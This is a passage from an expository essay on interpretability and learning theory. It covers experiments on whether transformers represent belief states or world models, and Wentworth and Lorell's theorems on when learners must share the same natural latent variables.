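Bayes' rule processes a sequence one symbol at a time, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how this difference affects the representation. The researchers trained one-layer transformers on versions of Mess3 and examined the residual stream after the attention step, which combines information from different positions, and again after the next step, which works on each position separately. The activations formed a fractal at both points, but matched the correct beliefs only at the second.

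The attention step adds up a correction for each past token, equal to the amount that token alone would change the observer's starting belief, allowing for the time since it appeared. In one version of Mess3, the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.7, and each state emits its own symbol with probability 0.6. In this version, the correction for a token is multiplied by 0.55 at every step, and the trained network's attention weights fell at the same rate.

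Adding corrections gives the right answer for one token but not for several, because the effect of new evidence depends on what the observer already believes. We can calculate the error for a run of identical symbols.

| Identical symbols seen | Belief in the favoured state, by Bayes' rule | By adding separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.827 |
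| Very many | 0.818 | 0.926 |

The step after attention bends the intermediate shape into nearly the correct one, though Piotrowski and colleagues did not fully characterise this bending. They could predict the intermediate fractal in detail when the symbols were moderately informative, but their predictions were less accurate outside that range.

Their theory also predicted that a single attention head (a unit that computes one set of weights) would fail if the hidden state changes often enough. The correction for a token then alternates between positive and negative with distance, and one head cannot produce this pattern because attention weights cannot be negative. Networks with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted less well. Networks with two heads used one for the positive contributions and the other for the negative ones, and recovered the predicted geometry. These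 departures from Bayes' rule followed from the transformer's design, and they show that whether one finds a sufficient statistic can depend on which layer one examines.

### A hidden variable in natural-looking text

Experiments on toy processes don't show whether networks track hidden variables in realistic text, where nobody knows the correct belief state. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addressed this by adding a known variable to text written by a language model. At each token, Jerpelea pushed the writing model's activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. This produced 400,000 documents of ordinary-looking text, about 102 million tokens.

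A transformer with 110 million parameters then learned from the text alone. Jerpelea compared it with an ideal observer that knew the ring and the writing model's exact probabilities. Two control networks learned from other texts by the same writing model, one from texts with no planted variable and the other from texts with the same eight directions, where each change could lead to any of the other seven.

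The ideal observer identified the active direction for 76.2 per cent of tokens. A linear readout from the trained network identified it for 57.7 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing, and recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. The control trained on random jumps came close, with 52 per cent and an R² of 0.41. Most of the readout's success therefore comes from detecting the effects of the eight directions on recent words, and only the remaining difference suggests that the network learned the ring. As expected, the difference vanished in the part of each document before the first change of direction, where the ring does not help to identify the direction.

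The network's average activations for each of the eight directions gave better evidence for the ring. A network that retains information about recent text could appear to have a ring just because the previous direction was always a neighbour, so Jerpelea used only tokens from before the first change. Among the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true order fitted the averages best. In both controls, it ranked near the middle. The circular pattern explained 38 per cent of the variation between the averages. So the network had learned how the hidden variable moves, although its belief state was far less accurate than the ideal observer's.

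### Adding up evidence about a common cause

A network might succeed on familiar sequences by memorising what follows each one. *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested whether networks could apply the same inference to combinations they had never had to predict from. The sequences consist of groups of three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. The cause has two equally likely values, and each effect matches it with probability p. The three vocabularies have p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

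Before the cause appears, predicting the rest of the group requires only knowing which tokens are still to come and the log-odds of the cause, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of its two values. Each effect adds or subtracts log [p / (1 − p)]. With p = 0.8, one effect gives log-odds of about 1.39, two that agree give 2.77 (a probability of 0.94), and two that disagree cancel out.

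Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each. For one vocabulary, they never trained the networks to predict the cause after both effects. The networks still did far better on these cases than a random baseline, but their divergence from the correct probabilities was about ten times their average over all positions. They also underestimated how much a second effect that agreed with the first should add.

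The mechanism explains this shortfall. After attention, one direction in the residual stream indicated which value of the cause the evidence favoured, but not how strongly, because attention roughly averages the tokens and two agreeing effects therefore give about the same result as one. The final normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size, supplied most of the missing strength. The vector was shorter after two effects than after one, so rescaling enlarged it more. In the unseen cases, the vector shrank only 67 per cent as much as in the familiar ones.

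To test whether the network uses this direction, Mohammadpour and Franke added multiples of it to the residual stream. The predicted log-odds of the cause changed, and the prediction for the other effect changed with them in the proportion that Bayes' rule requires. This is evidence that the network uses the direction as a belief state, which a readout alone could not show. But the tokens had clear and consistent roles in all three vocabularies, which probably made the inference easier to transfer than it would be in natural language.

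### What a linear readout can establish

If a linear readout recovers the exact belief state, the representation is sufficient for predicting the future. An imperfect readout can establish only approximate sufficiency. Neither result shows that the representation is minimal. In the Mess3 experiment, the regression used two dimensions out of 64, and the others could have held surplus information about the past. A copy of the input would also contain the belief state, although a linear probe might not extract it.

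Comparing a trained network with one that has random weights helps show how much a readout depends on training. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) makes this comparison on hidden Markov models with four states and six symbols, varying how clearly the symbols reveal the state. The table gives the average divergence, in nats, between the exact beliefs and those that a linear probe recovered, so lower values are better.

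| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Last four symbols only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
| Moderately | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Barely | 0.0029 | 0.0029 | 0.0004 |

Training made almost no difference, and a probe given only the last four symbols did better than either network. In these processes, recent symbols nearly determine the belief state, and random weights preserve enough information about those symbols for a probe to estimate it. Training was also very short, with no more than about 150 updates per network (1,200 sequences, batches of 256 and at most 30 passes through the data). The result shows that a good fit alone can be uninformative, but it does not contradict Shai and colleagues, whose fit improved during training.

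Interventions gave clearer results. X sorted the trained networks' activations into four clusters, matched each to a hidden state, and replaced the activation at one position with the average of a chosen cluster. When the symbols were clear, this reduced the divergence between the network's prediction and the correct one for the chosen state from 0.785 to 0.323 nats. Using the wrong cluster raised it to 0.938. Swapping in activations from other sequences also changed the output more when they came from a different cluster than when they came from the same one. The difference was 0.227 nats with clear symbols and 0.002 with the least informative ones. The networks therefore used information about the state when the symbols provided enough of it.

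The rule for stopping training may explain that weak result. Training ended once a network's loss was within 0.02 nats of the minimum. When symbols barely reveal the state, the past may provide little more than 0.02 nats of information about the next symbol, so a network could reach that loss without learning to track the state.

### Do networks merge equivalent pasts?

One can test minimality without looking inside a network by checking whether it makes the same predictions after pasts that have the same future. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* for deterministic finite automata, which have a finite number of states and in which the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, two pasts lead to the same state of the smallest such automaton exactly when they allow the same continuations.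 Its states are therefore like causal states, except that they depend only on which futures are possible, not on how probable each one is.

Checking only whether a model's next symbol is valid can miss a complete failure to track the past. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each. A model that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, although it has no information about the board.

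Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "north" or "southwest". The researchers trained transformers on shortest routes, on slightly varied shortest routes, or on random walks. To test merging, they took two routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination, and compared the continuations that a model accepted after each. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. To test separation, they compared routes that led to different states.

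| Training data | Legal next turns | Intersection recovered by linear probe | Equivalent routes merged | Real differences found | Reported differences that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 35% |
| Varied shortest routes | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 37% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 99% |

The low separation scores partly reflect the choice of target. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to legal detours, so it would miss most of the differences between states that the test measures. The choice of target does not explain the failures to merge, because two equivalent routes have the same best continuation. It also does not explain the results for the model trained on random walks, which separated different states almost perfectly but merged equivalent ones only half the time.

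Detours also exposed weaknesses. When the researchers replaced 10 per cent of turns with the legal turn that the model considered least likely, the model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes for only 6 per cent of rides. The model trained on random walks produced valid routes for every ride at that rate, but for only 51 per cent when they replaced three quarters of the turns. On logic puzzles about seating, GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but treated equivalent sets of clues alike only 21 per cent of the time. The best of the eight language models did so 53 per cent of the time.

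Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's activations and found a much better map than its behaviour had suggested. For 99.6 per cent of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position from the activations at least 90 per cent of the time. They also edited the activations by subtracting the direction for the current intersection and adding the direction for another. In 200 trials, the model then chose the right move for the new intersection 93 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent when they used random intersections.

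Beckmann and colleagues traced most of the errors to interference. The directions for 4,516 intersections lie mostly within 244 dimensions, so they overlap. On long rides that are still far from their destination, which were rare in training, the signal for the current position weakens and the model can respond to the wrong intersection. They also repeated the merging test. In all 146 pairs of routes they examined, including the 94 that failed, the activations indicated the correct shared intersection. The failures arose later, during difficult continuations. Strengthening the correct position signal raised the merging score from 0.52 to 0.69.

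This reply supports sufficiency better than minimality. Two routes can produce activations that both indicate the right intersection but differ in ways that affect later predictions. Such activations contain surplus information about the route. The reply also does not hold for the models trained on shortest routes. In the smaller one, only 12.7 per cent of intersections met the 90 per cent standard.

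Changing the training objective can help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, and reports that this gives a more accurate taxi map and more compact representations. When Beckmann and colleagues compared two networks of the same size, the extra objective raised the merging score only from 0.52 to 0.56, but the share of streets they could recover rose from 82 to 95 per cent. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that, on the same task, bringing routes with shared futures closer together slightly reduced the model's precision in separating different ones, though a further training term preserved or improved it.

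### Board games and planets

A network that summarises its input by the true state should easily learn new tasks that depend only on that state. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained networks on sequences, then trained them further on small data sets in which the answer was a function of the true state. They checked whether the networks gave the same answers to new inputs that shared a state and different answers to inputs that did not.

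Researchers assigned a random label of 0 or 1 to each position in the board game Othello. A transformer already trained to predict moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, where 1 is perfect, and an untrained one scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the trained transformer scored 0.62 and the untrained one 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the transformer more likely to rely on the board position in new tasks.

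The networks instead tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained them to reconstruct the board, the result was often wrong but had exactly the right set of legal moves, a coarser summary that suffices for predicting the next token. Beckmann and colleagues found a related pattern in the taxi model, which represented intersections with the same legal turns along similar directions while still keeping the intersections distinct. It learned the groups early in training and the individual intersections later. A network may thus contain the full state but arrange it so that the distinctions relevant to the next token dominate what it learns from a few new examples.

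In the best-known experiment in the 2025 paper, a transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planetary orbits from 10 million simulated sequences, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Its predictions were poor, and when a program searched for a formula to describe them, it found a different, nonsensical law for each sample of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass.

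These results show that a network can predict accurately without learning a usable law of gravity. But the force on a planet is harder to predict than its path, because the force is proportional to the planet's mass, which hardly affects the path around a much heavier star. A summary can therefore be sufficient for the path while containing very little information about the mass. The comparison model that recovered the correct law was given the masses directly, so the network may have failed partly because it lacked information that its training target did not require.

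*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identified another problem with the original network, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random initial vector. The network therefore started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, the best linear readout of position from these vectors had an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a simpler set of orbits, using continuous coordinates and adding noise to the past positions to make the predictions more stable.

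What the networks then represented depended on how many past positions they received. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. With only two, they recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Liu and colleagues call the first kind of network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian networks predicted more accurately.

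Both kinds of summary can be minimal sufficient. The strength of gravity is the same throughout these data, so without noise, a planet's last two positions determine its orbit and its place on that orbit, and vice versa. The conversion between the two descriptions is not linear, so two networks could keep exactly the same information about a planet's future while a linear probe for force works almost perfectly on one and noticeably less well on the other.

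## When two learners must have the same minimal summary

The third premise of the argument for shared concepts is that minimal sufficient statistics for the same target are unique up to relabelling. This is a theorem when both learners observe the target, such as a label or the rest of a sequence. But many human concepts resemble latent variables, which a learner posits to explain its observations. Two learners can posit different latent variables and still make the same predictions. John Wentworth and the AI alignment researcher David Lorell have found conditions under which one learner's latent variable must be computable from another's. Their theorem is simple, but its conditions seldom hold exactly. Extending it to a looser kind of latent variable involved a failed proof and another year of work.

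### Same predictions, different latent variables

Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias twice, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. The flips are both heads with probability 1/3, both tails with probability 1/3, and different with probability 1/3. Alice explains this with a latent variable, the coin's bias, which can take any value from 0 to 1. Bob instead assumes there are two equally common kinds of coin, one that lands heads with probability 1/2 + 1/√12 (about 79 per cent) and one with probability 1/2 − 1/√12 (about 21 per cent). Bob's model gives every outcome the same probability as Alice's.

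Each latent variable explains why the flips tend to agree, since the flips are independent given either one. But Alice's model has a continuous bias where Bob's has two kinds of coin, and neither variable has a counterpart in the other model. Longer runs of flips would show which model was better, but no number of separate pairs could.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, associate this problem with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that theories with very different internal structures can make identical predictions. Yet people do seem to converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which they could not do without already having narrowed down the likely meanings. Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when such convergence is guaranteed.

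### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Their work belongs to a programme that Wentworth built around the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Jenner and colleagues divide into two claims. The Universality Hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The Redundant Information Hypothesis is that these abstractions are functions of information that is conserved or appears in many places at once. The first could be true even if the second is wrong about what the systems share.

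Any small patch of a rotating gear reveals how fast the whole gear turns, so the gear's rotation speed is highly redundant information. The exact velocity of a single atom is not redundant, because it can't be determined from a distant patch. According to the Universality Hypothesis, different systems might track the gear's rotation, temperature or mass, but hardly any would track the thermal motion of a particular atom.

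The hypothesis also requires natural abstractions to be roughly discrete. A system could track a weighted sum of the gear's speed and temperature, and varying the weights gives a continuous range of possible concepts. Redundancy does not exclude these mixtures, since any patch of the gear reveals them too. Universality therefore requires a further reason why learners would settle on speed and temperature separately.

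An early result of the programme, the Telephone Theorem, concerns information that survives over long distances. For example, a line of people might pass on a two-bit message, with each person repeating the first bit correctly but getting the second wrong 10 per cent of the time. After one step, the second bit still carries 0.53 bits of information about the original, but after ten steps only 0.008. Far down the line, people can know only the first bit of the original message.

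When each variable in a chain depends only on the one before it, the data processing inequality implies that information about the first variable never increases along the chain. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. The theorem states that the successive variables' minimal sufficient statistics for the first variable converge to a limit. Wentworth concluded that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost.

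Jenner and colleagues, who wrote out a full proof of the theorem, point out that most useful abstractions disappear in the limit of large distance. The rotation of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy. The theorem does not describe the intermediate distances at which people use these abstractions.

### Mediation and redundancy

*Natural Latents* avoids the infinite limit by considering as few as two observed parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable Λ may satisfy two conditions.

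- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common. The error is the information they still share, I(X₁; X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines Λ. The error for each part is the uncertainty that remains, H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂). The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, for example.

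A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The main theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable, even if they come from different models.

Suppose the conditions hold exactly, and let R be a redundant variable, so that R can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Given a mediator M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the two computed copies of R are independent too. But the copies are always equal, and a variable can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it has no uncertainty left. R is therefore a function of M. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R given M is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

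A natural latent is a mediator that every other mediator determines, so it is the smallest mediator. It is also a redundant variable that determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable. If Alice and Bob each have a natural latent for the same two parts, each latent is a function of the other.

An exact natural latent of X₁ and X₂ is a minimal sufficient statistic of each part for the other, which connects natural latents to the older theory. It is sufficient because it is a function of X₁ that makes the rest of X₁ irrelevant to X₂. It is minimal because every other sufficient statistic of X₁ for X₂ is a mediator and therefore determines the latent. The same argument holds with X₁ and X₂ exchanged, and both directions give the same variable.

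The theorem also makes part of the argument for shared concepts depend less on compression. Suppose a network reads the first half of a document and its working memory is sufficient for predicting the second half. The memory is then a mediator, so it determines every variable that can be recovered from either half alone, no matter how much extra information it holds.

This guarantee is weak for realistic errors. If the network's loss is 0.029 bits per token above the minimum, it may have lost up to 14 bits of information over the 500 tokens in the second half of a document. If the document has one of 32 equally likely topics, and the topic can be recovered from either half, knowing it takes only five bits, so the theorem cannot rule out that the network has lost the topic entirely.

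### Why nothing weaker guarantees translation

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and that each has a latent variable that mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he has chosen, only if hers is a natural latent.

This is because X₁ is itself a mediator. Once X₁ is known, learning X₂ can't reduce uncertainty about it. Bob could therefore use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's in either case, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

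Bob's choice in this proof is strange, because using all of X₁ as a latent variable means memorising half of the data without forming any concept. The converse shows that mediation and agreement on predictions are not enough for a guarantee. It leaves open whether two learners that favour simple explanations, or share an architecture, would agree anyway.

If only Alice's latent is natural, Bob's is guaranteed to determine hers, but hers may not determine Bob's, which may contain much more information. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this result could help scientists choose concepts that any later theory explaining the same observations must be able to express.

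### Temperature and the median of a coin

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. Any chunk of gas large enough to contain many particles gives a precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is approximately redundant. Collisions quickly scramble everything else, so the details of well-separated chunks are nearly independent given the temperature. Two learners that explain how the chunks are related should therefore each have a variable from which one can compute the temperature.

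A second example illustrates the theorem numerically. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails was more common (the median result). She does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the two medians nearly always match. They may differ when the bias is close to one half, as it is for only a few per cent of coins. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

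The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent once it is known. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. Tracking the two redundancy errors separately lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, since the first batch determines its own median exactly.

However, the median is not a natural latent. If the first batch contains 700 heads, the second probably contains about 700 too, but the median shows only that heads were more common. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. Two learners can therefore easily agree on a redundant variable that misses most of what the parts have in common.

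How one groups the observations also matters. Wentworth and Lorell's error bound grows with the number of parts, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 parts gives a poor guarantee for the die's bias, while treating them as two batches of 500 gives a much better one.

### When no natural latent exists

An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X₁ always equals some function of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that shared value. The table of their joint probabilities must therefore split into separate blocks, with X₁ and X₂ independent within each block, and the natural latent is the label of the block.

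The pair of coin flips that Alice and Bob explained differently has no such structure. All four outcomes are possible, so the only quantity that can be computed from the first flip alone and also from the second alone is a constant, and a constant cannot explain why the flips tend to agree. Neither learner's latent variable is natural, which is why the two could differ.

Most correlated quantities in ordinary life are like this. Suppose the heights of parents and their adult children follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.5. If we guess that a child is taller than average exactly when the parent is, we will be right two thirds of the time. "Taller than average" is therefore far from redundant across the pair, so it is not a natural latent. People still use and share concepts like it without difficulty, and the theorems do not explain such cases.

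### From noisy latents to definite ones

The redundancy condition above requires each part to fix the exact value of the latent. Even the bias of Carol's coin fails this test, because no finite number of flips determines it exactly. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced this strict version. An earlier "stochastic" version requires only that, once one part is known, the other adds little information about the latent. For the bias, the second batch of 1,000 flips adds about half a bit.

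A reader of one of Wentworth and Lorell's posts gave the example of a room whose temperature affects whether a mirror fogs and whether a person has goose pimples. If both change at about the same temperature, someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin. The exact temperature remains unknown, so it is a stochastic natural latent. Either sign shows whether the temperature is above or below the threshold, so that fact is a deterministic natural latent.

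Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, so does a deterministic one that is nearly as good. This is true in the exact case, where removing any added noise leaves the block label. The general case mattered in practice because stochastic latents are easier to look for in data. One searches for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. The conjecture would guarantee that a definite shared quantity lay behind such a triple. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof.

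In August they announced their own proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. It first replaced the latent with a new one, drawn at random from the latent's distribution given X₂ alone. The new latent satisfies one redundancy condition exactly. To bound the error in the other, the proof needed a lemma from *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* that the replacement increases this error at most ninefold.

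To prove the lemma, Wentworth and Lorell shrank all the errors towards zero, where they expected the Kullback–Leibler divergence to behave like a squared distance. They could then get from the original distribution to the new one in three short steps. If the steps are equally long, the total distance is at most three times the length of one step, so the total divergence is at most nine times the divergence of one step.

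Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the mistake while working through the argument. The approximation holds when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, but shrinking the probabilities left some ratios unchanged. For example, dividing probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4 by a thousand makes their difference tiny, but one is still four times the other. Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold, and later ones in which it grew without limit, so no constant would make the lemma true.

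Wentworth and Lorell at first thought it more than 80 per cent likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. But a search for counterexamples to the conjecture found none. In every case tried, the best deterministic latent had at most about twice the error of the best stochastic one. In October 2025, Lorell published a partial substitute, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, which measures errors with a different divergence. Gillen and Harwood kept working on the original problem. *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* proves, for instance, that if a latent is a function of both parts together, its redundancy errors are at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂). These bounds settle the original problem only when each part nearly determines the other.

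Lorell proved the conjecture in August 2026, after about a month of using language models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two parts with finitely many possible values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most C times the total for any stochastic latent. The same constant C works for every distribution. The first proof gave C = 1771. Further Lean proofs lowered this to 698 and then to 96, and other Lean proofs extended the result to more than two parts, with a bound that depends on the number of parts. C cannot be less than about 1.95, and Lorell expects the true value to lie between 2 and 5.

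### A limit on the theorem, and the cost of a large constant

The theorem bounds the sum of the errors. A stronger version would require the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one and allow only the redundancy errors to grow. Claude Opus 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a counterexample to the stronger version.

Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ be a copy of X₁ that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The stochastic latent reveals X₁ with probability 0.01 and is otherwise blank.

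| Latent variable | Mediation error | Total redundancy error |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ with probability 0.01, otherwise blank | 0.526 bits | 0.005 bits |
| Always blank | 0.531 bits | 0 bits |
| X₁ itself | 0 bits | 0.469 bits |

The blank latent narrowly misses the limit on mediation. Every other deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.469 bits, a hundred times that of the stochastic one, and making the stochastic latent blank more often raises this ratio without limit. Only a stochastic latent can mix two options in any proportion. If only the total error matters, the blank latent is almost exactly as good as the stochastic one, so the counterexample does not affect Lorell's theorem.

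When the constant C is large, however, the theorem's error bound is often higher than the error of a blank latent. A blank latent has no redundancy error, and its mediation error is the information that the two parts share, which is 3.9 bits for Carol's two batches. The coin's bias has stochastic errors of about one bit in total, so with C = 96 the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 96 bits. If C were 2, the bound would be about 2 bits, so some deterministic latent would have to capture part of what the batches share.

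In general, the theorem is informative only when the stochastic errors total less than the shared information divided by C. If two parts share 10 bits, the errors must total less than 0.006 bits for C = 1771, 0.1 bits for C = 96 and 5 bits for C = 2. The current proof shows that a suitable deterministic latent exists but does not provide a practical way to find it.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, also aims to identify latent variables on which different learners must agree, but selects them by code length. Abram Demski explains it in *Condensation* (2025) with an information desk where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When visitors arrive with one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The total amount of text fetched represents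 the code length.

Suppose that there are two questions, that each answer takes five bits, and that three of those bits are common to both.

| How the notebooks are organised | First question | Second question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete notebook for each question | 5 bits | 5 bits | 10 bits |
| Everything in one notebook | 7 bits | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| A shared notebook and two private ones | 5 bits | 5 bits | 7 bits |

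No scheme can use fewer bits than the last one, since its bit counts equal the entropies of the answers. Ordinary data compression aims only to reduce the final column, so a single notebook with everything jumbled together would suffice. Under condensation, a scheme does better if it separates what the questions share from what is specific to each.

Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if it reaches the minimum for every set of questions. In the calculation, a notebook may rely on more general ones that the clerk always fetches with it, as a notebook on fluid mechanics may rely on one about differential equations. If two people have perfect condensations, each notebook in one and the more general notebooks above it hold the same information as their counterparts in the other.

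In the example, the shared notebook is the natural latent. Condensation comes closer to describing a whole system of concepts. It keeps the private information, which natural latents leave out, and with three or more questions it can have separate variables for what the first two share and what all three share.

*Elementary Condensation* (2026) summarises the theory as the claim that there is a correct account of what concepts data contain, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will find it. "Well enough" is a strong requirement. A perfect condensation requires any single answer to reveal every latent variable that contributes to it, which is the redundancy condition again. One flip of a biased coin reveals little about the bias, so a set of single flips has no perfect condensation. Eisenstat also has a theorem for imperfect condensations, but in these the information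 in one variable can leak into its neighbours, and the correspondence holds only between groups of variables.

### Learners that nearly agree

The translation theorem assumes that both learners make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell themselves showed in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) how much the theorem depends on this assumption. In one example, a channel carries a million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the channel is broken and outputs random noise, and Bob is almost certain that it copies the message perfectly. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a thousand trillion.

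Alice's and Bob's predictions diverge by only about 50 bits, but their natural latents differ by a million bits. A blank latent is natural for Alice to within a billionth of a bit, while Bob's natural latent is the entire message, so a longer message would make the difference larger.

One reader replied that this is the right result, since Alice and Bob believe in very different worlds, and that a person and a network that have learned from similar data would not disagree in this way. The reply is plausible for this example, but a divergence of 50 bits is small for a trained network. A network whose loss is 0.029 bits per token above the minimum accumulates that much divergence from the true distribution in about 1,700 tokens. The total alone does not show whether the divergence comes from many harmless inaccuracies or from one serious difference in how the learners explain the data.

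One partial repair is to use a particular natural latent, built by redrawing each part of the data at random given the others. In the channel example, the two resulting latents still differ by a million bits, but what they imply about the message differs by only about 100 bits on average. Wentworth and Lorell proved a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of parts grows.

### Who decides what the parts are

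Both learners must also divide the observations the same way. Jenner and colleagues consider this a gap in every definition of natural abstractions so far, because a simple change of description can create or remove redundancy.

Their example is two particles that stay close together. Suppose that the centre of the pair varies with a standard deviation of 10, and that each particle's offset from the centre varies independently of the centre, with a standard deviation of 1. If both quantities follow bell curves, the positions of the two particles share 2.3 bits of information. But one can also describe the system by its centre and the separation between the particles, and these two numbers share no information. Physicists use both descriptions. A learner who used the second would have no reason to posit a common cause, because a blank latent is exactly natural in that description.

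Wentworth and Lorell state the assumption explicitly and usually picture parts that are separate in space or time. That is reasonable for two halves of a document or two regions of a photograph, but less clearly so for abstract subjects, where deciding what counts as a separate part may already require the concepts in question. Condensation has the same difficulty, since its results depend on the list of questions. Demski prefers to think of the list as whatever the learner wants to know, but then learners with different interests may arrive at different concepts.

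### From Bayesian models to networks

Alice and Bob are ideal Bayesian learners with explicit latent variables, whereas a trained network has only weights and activations. Applying the theorems to a network requires showing that some part of it acts as a mediator. A representation of one part of the data is a mediator if it is sufficient for predicting another part, but the theorem then guarantees only that the natural latent is some function of the representation, and that function could be infeasible to compute in practice.

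Jenner and colleagues give the extreme example of cryptographic functions that can be inverted in principle but not in practice. Condensation also leaves out this difficulty, since the clerks can follow any instructions, however laborious. A guarantee that people could recognise a network's concepts would also have to limit how hard the translation is.

There is also no theorem showing that training produces natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that two pressures together favour them. Predicting one part of the world from another through a narrow channel favours sending the smallest mediator, and coping with missing or faulty inputs favours relying on information that is available from many of them. But the channels inside large networks are often wide enough to carry much more than a natural latent, and the networks tested so far usually kept a good deal of surplus information.

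The theorems also assume much of what makes abstraction useful. They show what follows if a natural latent exists, but not that the world contains many, that they are small compared with the systems they summarise, or that they come in discrete units. The exponential-form results likewise assume rather than prove that a small summary exists, as Wentworth has acknowledged. Relaxing the conditions enough to include ordinary objects such as trees may allow so many natural latents that the ones a learner uses depend on its architecture, training and goals.

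In 2023, Jenner and colleagues disputed Wentworth's estimate that the core theory was 80 per cent complete, and one of them later wrote that the criticisms still stood. *Natural Latents* has since answered one criticism by giving explicit error bounds for a finite number of parts. Jenner and colleagues also worried that nobody had run a major experiment on the hypothesis, which Wentworth regards as mainly an empirical claim.

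## Which concepts networks share with each other and with people

The theorems about minimal summaries show when two learners must agree, but not whether networks and people meet the conditions. The argument for shared concepts assumes that they do, and its fourth premise is that people face the same prediction problem as a network and summarise it in a nearly minimal way. Experiments only partly support this. Networks largely agree with one another and with people about which broad categories things belong to, but they agree less about how similar things are. Image classifiers also rely on some patterns that people cannot see.

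### When sharing should occur

A minimal sufficient statistic groups inputs by the information they give about the target. Whether two learners form the same groups therefore depends on what each observes, what each has to predict and how much each can store.

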